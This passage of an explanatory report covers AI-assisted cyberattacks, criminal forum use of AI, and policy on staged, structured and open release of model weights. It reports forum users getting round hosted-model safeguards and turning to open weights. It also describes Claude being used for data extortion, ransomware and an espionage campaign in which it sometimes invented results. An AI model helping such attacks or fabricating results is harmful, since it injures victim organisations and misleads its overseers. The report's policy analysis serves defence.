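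AI-assisted searches seem to find many flaws that attackers don't want to use. Microsoft's October 2026 update covered 1,415 flaws by Talos's count, and attackers had exploited one of them. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws found with AI. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack.

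None of these figures counts attacks. An attacker can use one old flaw against thousands of companies, so attacks could rise sharply even if the list of exploited flaws didn't grow.

### What offenders do with AI

Criminals discuss their tools on forums, and the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected these discussions for years. Hughes and colleagues selected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read over 20,000 more discussions. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

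Novices got little out of AI because they already had cheap or free scripts that worked better than the ones a chatbot wrote. People who could already program found AI useful, mostly for ordinary programming jobs like finding errors. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw.

Sellers advertised chatbots supposedly made for crime, but users seldom described any success with them. The apparent developers of one chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted model, and that anyone could get the same results from GPT-J, the open-weight model it was built on. They had packaged public weights as a tool, but it added little because the model was weak.

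AI made more difference to fraud and spam. Offenders used it to fill websites with text that attracts advertising money, to run fake social media accounts and to write to the victims of romance scams. These schemes earn very little per attempt, so they depend on volume. But many users complained that AI had crowded their markets and reduced their profits.

From late 2024, forum users complained that methods for getting round a hosted model's safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a method keeps working because nobody updates the user's copy. They found these models slower and much less capable, and the hardware expensive. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards on hosted models held back large-scale abuse, even though individuals could get round them.

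From January 2026, programming with AI became normal on the forums, as it did in legitimate companies. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Others completed a project with AI but couldn't make money from it, much as we would expect from the marketplace data.

The study could easily miss successful methods, because people who have found a profitable one have good reason not to describe it on a public forum, and organised groups talk in private. The researchers reply that new methods usually create a market in guides and services, which they would have noticed. They also tried sorting the threads with a small open-weight model. It identified relevant threads fairly well but put nearly all of them in the wrong category, so their conclusions are based on human reading.

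AI developers see a different group of offenders, because they can examine what people do on their own services. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. Another had used it to write ransomware, which they offered for sale at $400 to $1,200. This person apparently couldn't have programmed the difficult parts alone. The second case is an example of the supplier effect, because the buyers didn't need to use AI.

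In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, mostly by running ordinary open-source security tools. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results. Outside researchers doubted that the AI had made as much difference as Anthropic's estimate implied.

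These reports show what is possible, but not how common it is. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Hughes and colleagues point out that security firms profit when a threat looks large. A developer's reports also leave out abuse of weights that people run themselves, which makes hosted models look more important than they are.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The forum data end in July 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using agent software that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they combined it with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to closed models from illegal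 resellers.

The NCSC said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacks. The software worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. It was easy to detect, although later versions may not be. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

All three layers contributed to these attacks. Instructions alone can't explain the timing, since people have known about such weaknesses for years, but agents may have made existing instructions more useful. The growth in exploited flaws has come mainly from flaws that vendors had already disclosed, so Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploit code. A patch shows what its maker changed, and an agent can work through more patches than a person would have time to read.

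The agent software is the most direct explanation, because it lets a general model carry out an attack. It also fits the NCSC's account, in which the speed and cost of attacks changed. But the software needs a capable model, and early open models had disappointed forum users. By mid-2026, AISI found that the best open model was only about seven months behind closed ones on long simulated attacks. Better models may therefore explain why packaged tools like these became useful in 2026.

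Open weights were only one way to get such a model. Suppose that the agent software leads to 30 additional attacks a week if the attackers have either an open model or resold access, and to none if they have neither:

| What is available | Additional attacks |
|---|---|
| Agent software alone | 0 |
| Open model or resold access, without the software | 0 |
| Agent software and open model | 30 |
| Agent software and resold access | 30 |
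| All three | 30 |

If only the open model or only the resellers disappeared, attackers would switch to the other source and the number of attacks would not change. Averaging what each component adds over every order in which the three could arrive credits the software with 20 attacks and each source of models with 5. A developer would correctly say that publishing one more open model adds no attacks, and a company could say that pursuing resellers would prevent none. Restricting access to models would prevent the attacks only if it covered both sources.

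Resold accounts and open models probably aren't equally useful to attackers. A company can cancel a resold account when it notices the abuse, and Hughes and colleagues found many forum scams that offered fake access to Claude. An open model is more dependable and leaves no record with a provider. Open weights would therefore matter more as companies got better at stopping resellers. To measure how much each source helps attackers, investigators would have to record which model each attacker used and how they got it.

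The rise may also be smaller than it looks. Some of these attackers would previously have done the same work by hand, so in their case attacks with AI have replaced attacks without it. Noisy software is also easier to notice, so defenders may be counting a larger share of attempts. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that at the start of November officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. That is consistent with the later statement, because attackers can make more attempts on old weaknesses without exploiting the new ones.

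AI models' cyber capabilities are still improving. On 1 December, the NCSC described a "significant step up" after two models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). If open models stay about seven months behind on such tasks, anyone could have this ability by the middle of 2027.

### The case for publishing security tools

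Attackers took their agent software from security professionals, who publish it partly so that companies can test their own defences. Trying to break in is the most convincing way to find out whether an intruder could. Public tools let small organisations do this without hiring a specialist, and let students learn the work. Defenders can also study a public tool and learn to recognise it, which they can't do with one that a criminal has written in private. The NCSC's remark that these attacks are easy to detect partly supports this argument.

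Defenders' further claim that criminals would have the tools anyway is doubtful for the less skilled ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that the cybercrime underground produces very little new technology and mostly adapts what universities, companies and governments have made. If so, a published tool can give many criminals something they would not have developed themselves, or not for a long time. States and the best-organised groups, however, can pay people to write their own.

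The benefits of publishing a tool also depend on what defenders do afterwards. A large company can test its systems every week and fix what it finds, but a small one may never hear about the tool. Criminals need only find the organisations that haven't acted. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technical leaders, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

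Tools differ in how much they help attackers and defenders. A program that only detects a flaw in a company's systems is nearly as useful for defence as one that also breaks in, and it leaves an attacker with more work to do. Delay can also help defenders, as in Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison. For the same reason, developers of AI models that are good at finding flaws have offered them to selected defenders first. But many owners of the devices that Mirai took over did not know there was anything to fix, so more time would not have helped them.

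## What the evidence means for staged and partial release

Anyone who makes something others could misuse can choose how much of it to publish, when, and to whom. Customers of attack services, teenagers using undressing apps and novices in a laboratory lacked different things, so a restriction that stops one group may not affect another.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* sorts the choices for an AI system into six levels. Its author, Irene Solaiman, places systems by how their developers first released them:

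| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image model Imagen |
| Staged | A series of releases, with time between them | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app where they can try the model | The image service Midjourney |
| API | A connection through which their own software can use the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
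| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from an international research group |

Further down the table, outsiders can study a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over misuse. Staged release is a timetable that can lead to any of the later levels, so it doesn't quite fit on this scale. A developer can also limit a hosted or downloadable model to approved people. Solaiman considers approval unreliable for downloads, since one approved person can pass the file to others, but thinks it still makes sharing harder.

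As Solaiman and colleagues pointed out two years later, who can use a system depends on more than its level of release. It also depends on the cost of running the system, people's technical skill, and whether the system does what they need, for instance in their own language. An easy interface on a closed model may therefore help an unskilled abuser more than public weights that need expensive hardware. After release, compression can make a model run on cheaper machines, and someone else can add an interface, so a developer can't assume that weights few people can run today will remain hard to run.

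### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The company had built four versions, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion weights. At first it published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It released the second in May, the third in August and the largest in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

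Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that during GPT-2's nine-month staged release, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums whose users had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. The staff found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage, but it had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. A few described explicit plans, but nobody shared clearly malicious code. OpenAI couldn't observe states or sophisticated criminal groups in this way, and it thought these were the most likely to have the means and the motive.

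Four universities and institutes studied the larger models under legal agreements or through a secure interface. The Cornell team's work suggested that each increase in model size did less than the last to help the text fool readers. Sharing the models this way was slow because OpenAI negotiated at length with each partner and found no standard agreement that suited them all. Each additional partner also made a leak more likely.

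Meanwhile, other people were replicating GPT-2. A student in Munich did so and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published their version, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI tried to find out how far such efforts had got, but mostly failed. It concluded that withholding the largest version couldn't stop motivated people from replicating it once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions.

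GPT-2 may have been too weak to be of much use to anyone, so the absence of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. For most of the nine months, the largest version wasn't public, so OpenAI was watching for misuse of smaller ones. That is useful evidence about a larger model only if the larger model does the same things somewhat better, because nobody can misuse an ability that the smaller models don't have.

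OpenAI's predictions have held up better. It expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill. It also named easy interfaces as a substantial threat, citing a deepfake app and a simple program for flooding websites with traffic as precedents. The later evidence on undressing apps and attack services supports this.

Outside testers are in a weaker position than OpenAI's account suggests, because a company that grants early access can also withdraw it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

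### What each restriction stops and who pays for it

Since 2019, developers and governments have tried restrictions on all three layers:

| Restriction | Whom it mainly stops | Who bears the cost | Can the publisher reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving details out of a paper | People who could follow the method but not work it out | Scientists who want to check or use the work | Yes, by publishing the details |
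| Leaving data out of training | People who can't retrain the model | Researchers in the excluded field | Yes, with further training |
| Identity checks and monitoring | Casual or repeat abusers of a hosted service | All customers, who lose some privacy | Yes, at once |
| App-store rules | People who use whatever is easiest to find | Stores, and developers of lawful apps | Yes, quickly |
| Laws against tools | Sellers who want to operate openly | Providers, courts and some lawful users | Yes, but slowly |
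| Delaying weights | Everyone, for a time | Researchers and small companies | Yes, but publication is permanent |
| Structured access to a model | People who fail the vetting | People without a recognised institution | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Publishing weights only after tests | Everyone, if the tests reveal a danger | The developer, who pays for the tests | Yes, until it publishes |

All of these decisions are easier to loosen than to tighten. For example, a journal that withholds details can still print them next year, but it can't take them back once people have read them.

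### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

In the dispute over the H5N1 papers, the advisers struggled to judge how well redaction would work because they didn't know how many readers could work out the missing details. AI developers face a similar question about training data. A language model can learn published instructions and explain them to anyone, so a developer may want to remove the hazardous ones before training.

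Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. Removing knowledge from a finished model is much harder. Some of the best methods appear only to hide it, and fail after a very small amount of further training.

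Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. An AI agent with a search engine can look up a document its developer left out. Filtering is therefore a better defence against knowledge that is hard to find than against a manual that is easy to download. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer may remove too much or too little.

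One prominent example from biology is Evo 2, a DNA model whose weights the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published in 2025. Its developers trained it on genomes from all forms of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 did poorly on those viruses, which also made it less useful to scientists who study them for medicine or farming.

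The exclusion made misuse take more work, but not impossible. Many viral genomes are in public databases, and researchers who later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of them recovered part of the missing ability. In 2025, doing this required knowing how to train such models. The case study by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black suggests that coding agents may be weakening this protection.

### Checks and laws for packaged tools

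The provider of a hosted service can check who its customers are and cancel the accounts of those who abuse it. Complaints on criminal forums suggest that these controls have some effect, but criminals can buy resold accounts, and the safeguards often hinder legitimate biologists.

App stores can reach people who would never look for a tool on a technical forum. Apple and Google have removed many apps that advertise undressing. To catch the unsafe face-swapping apps that don't advertise it, a store would have to test what each app does, which would cost more and could delay harmless apps.

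Governments have recently begun to ban the tools themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act, covering child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people who haven't consented. Providers may not market a system for making such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Businesses and other organisations may not use any AI system to make it. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The AI Act doesn't cover purely personal use, so a teenager who misuses an app falls under ordinary criminal law.

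Developers of open-weight models have somewhat lighter duties. Their safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", and when regulators judge a developer's response to misuse, they have to consider how it released the system. A company that publishes an image model with sensible safeguards would therefore probably not break the law if a stranger retrained the model to remove them, but the stranger would break it by offering the result as an undressing service. In April, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, had warned that a ban could restrict open-source AI too much, and the final wording partly addresses that concern.

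*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a check of the ten most visited undressing sites on the morning the ban began. Nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and their main change in response to the law seemed to be a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. When Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded an AI-generated portrait to ten sites, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

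One morning is too soon to judge the ban. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects identifiable people and the portrait didn't show a real person. But a site that relies on a tick box has no way to check whether the person in a photograph has agreed. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or test them with real photographs that volunteers donated for the purpose. At least two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which is further evidence of the supplier effect.

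Britain's Crime and Policing Act covers tutorials, tools and models. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), it became law on 29 April 2026 and also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a new offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering an undressing tool, and the Home Office issued guidance on it to the police in October. A second government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes an offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, and the extension of an existing ban on written manuals for abusers to cover AI-generated material. The offence for models applies to specialised ones, but many undressing sites run on general image models with lawful uses.

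Minnesota was the first US state to ban nudification tools outright. The Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology* explains that, since 1 August 2026, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not let people use it to undress someone in a picture. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* gives a maximum penalty of $500,000 per violation. Grok's developer xAI sued, and FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* quotes the company's argument that the law is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". A federal court refused to suspend the law in July and again in September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that the second refusal was partly because xAI had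 waited almost three months to sue. The court has not yet made a final ruling on the free speech claim.

Bans like these will probably reduce casual use more than supply, since attack-for-hire sites soon returned after seizures and other deepfake forums grew after MrDeepFakes closed. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the EU to place duties on the businesses these sites depend on, including app stores, payment firms, web hosts and companies that register web addresses. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, directly or indirectly to deepfake pornography. Eight had a manipulated image online at the time, and 22 appeared on pages that put a link to an undressing app beside their name, biography or portrait.

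These pages are a good reason to act against suppliers, because a complaint about an image comes too late to protect the victim and leaves the link in place. Pressure from payment firms and similar businesses contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people and apparently to the closure of MrDeepFakes. But a cautious payment firm may also drop lawful businesses, which often cannot appeal to a court or regulator.

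### Delaying or limiting model weights

A developer that delays publishing weights has to keep them secure in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing its weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began.

Structured access lets people use a model under conditions while the developer keeps the weights. Developers of biology models have tried several versions of this. In May 2024, Google DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3, the successor to its protein model AlphaFold 2, only through a free website with a daily limit. Six months later, it published the code and let academics apply for the weights. DeepMind also had commercial reasons for restricting the model, and other groups soon published open models of similar accuracy. The company EvolutionaryScale published weights only for the smallest version of its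 protein model ESM3, after removing data on viruses and certain toxins from that version's training data, and kept the larger versions on its own computers.

These cases show that managed access is practical, but not that it prevented any harm, because nobody has measured what would have happened without it. Its drawbacks are easier to see. For example, a student at an unknown university may be as trustworthy as a professor at a famous one, but will find it harder to prove.

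In April 2026, Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too capable of finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave access to a limited group of organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. They could look for flaws and repair them before attackers had a comparable model. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind, as AISI's tests suggest, defenders have time to write many patches, but users still have to install them. Companies outside the group benefited less, and Anthropic had to decide which defenders mattered most.

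Other developers publish weights once they have tested them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Reflection did it with Beam, after each found that its model added little to what was already public. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access to a hosted version, and Z.AI published the weights last. The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI co-wrote, presents this as an example of good practice.

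The framework divides models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and a developer should suspend the release of a red one. Developers choose a zone by considering what the model can do, where people will use it and who might misuse it, then weighing these against society's ability to withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones because developers can't step in after releasing the weights.

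This standard is more cautious than comparing a model with its latest rivals, and developers following it should also review how risk accumulates over successive releases. But the framework leaves the choice of zone to the developer's overall judgement and doesn't specify a test result that would have kept GLM-5.3's weights private. Under the framework, the same model can also be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a vulnerable one, although published weights reach both at once. For a danger that can spread across borders, such as a virus, developers would have to base the threshold on the less prepared society.

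### The case for openness and the case for caution

Defenders of open release have good evidence that people use weights for valuable work. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, as do realistic tests of how an attacker might tamper with them. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later because no company can alter or withdraw their copy of the model. Tse and colleagues add that organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that people can adapt a model to languages its developer neglected. Small companies can compete without training their own model.

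Openness also limits the power of the largest developers. If only they hold the best models, they decide who may use them, and outsiders have to trust much of what they report about safety. These benefits have to be weighed against an uplift that researchers have often found to be small, as in the laboratory trial with novices. The largest known wave of sexual deepfakes came from Grok, a hosted service. Defenders of open release can fairly ask why the people who publish should bear the burden of proof.

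Those who urge caution reply that the trial results are too uncertain, and the models tested too old, to justify a permanent decision. xAI was able to restrict Grok within weeks, which nobody could have done with downloaded weights.

Weights can also become more useful after release, as the speech model in the dubbing example did once people had an agent to operate it. A developer can't test a model with agents that don't exist yet, so even an honest and thorough test before release can underestimate the eventual uplift.

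Both sides often accept the same studies and disagree largely about facts that nobody has measured well. They differ over how much current models help people who already have some training. A laboratory trial with about 100 such people would do more to settle this than another written test. They also disagree about how soon an equally good model would appear if one developer withheld its own. For GPT-2, it took a matter of months. Developers could record how long rivals take to match each withheld model, which would show whether delays usually achieve anything.

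People also disagree about what defenders would do with the extra time a delayed release gives them. Software companies can repair a known flaw in weeks, but a delay does little for someone whose photographs are already online. Nobody knows how much of the research that uses open weights could continue under structured access. Funders could find out by asking which projects needed the weights themselves and which needed only a reliable connection to the model. Better answers to these questions would narrow the dispute, though people could still disagree about whether a private company should decide who gets access to powerful technology.

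### The value of waiting

Developers have to decide before they know these facts, and it matters whether they can act on what they learn later. Suppose a company has built a speech model for dubbing films, and fraudsters might use it to imitate people's voices. The model will be useful for two years and does 30 units of good in each year it is available. There is a 20% chance that it also does 100 units of harm a year, and an 80% chance that it does none.

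The expected harm is 20 units a year whether the company hosts the model or publishes its weights, which leaves an expected net benefit of 10. By the end of the first year, the company will know whether the model is harmful, either from watching how people use it or from tests on the private model.

| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
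| Keep the model private for a year, then publish if it is harmless | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Host the model now, and close it if it is harmful | 10 | 24 | 34 |

The 24 is 80% of 30, because in those rows the company offers the model in the second year only if it has proved harmless. Publishing the weights now does more good than harm on average, but it is the worst of the three choices because the company can't act on what it learns. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

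The company therefore needs stronger evidence that the model is harmless before it publishes the weights than before it hosts the model. With these numbers, publishing at once is better than waiting only if the chance that the model is harmful is below about 18%, compared with 30% for hosting.

Waiting to test a model is better than publishing it immediately only if the company's tests catch at least 71% of dangerous models. If they miss half, waiting is worth 17 units, compared with 20 for publishing immediately. A small trial that would probably miss a serious danger is therefore a poor reason to delay, and finding no danger in such a trial is weak evidence that the model is safe.

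The benefits of openness can also change which release plan is best. If published weights did 40 units of good a year and a hosted model did 30, publishing at once would be worth 40 and hosting the model for both years would be worth 34. Hosting it for one year and then publishing the weights if it proved harmless would be worth 42.

A rival can remove any advantage of waiting. If another company is certain to publish an equal model after a year, the second year will bring the same benefits and harms whatever the first company does. The first company would then gain nothing by waiting and would lose the 10 units from the first year. A delay is most useful to a developer that is well ahead of its rivals or can persuade them to wait too.
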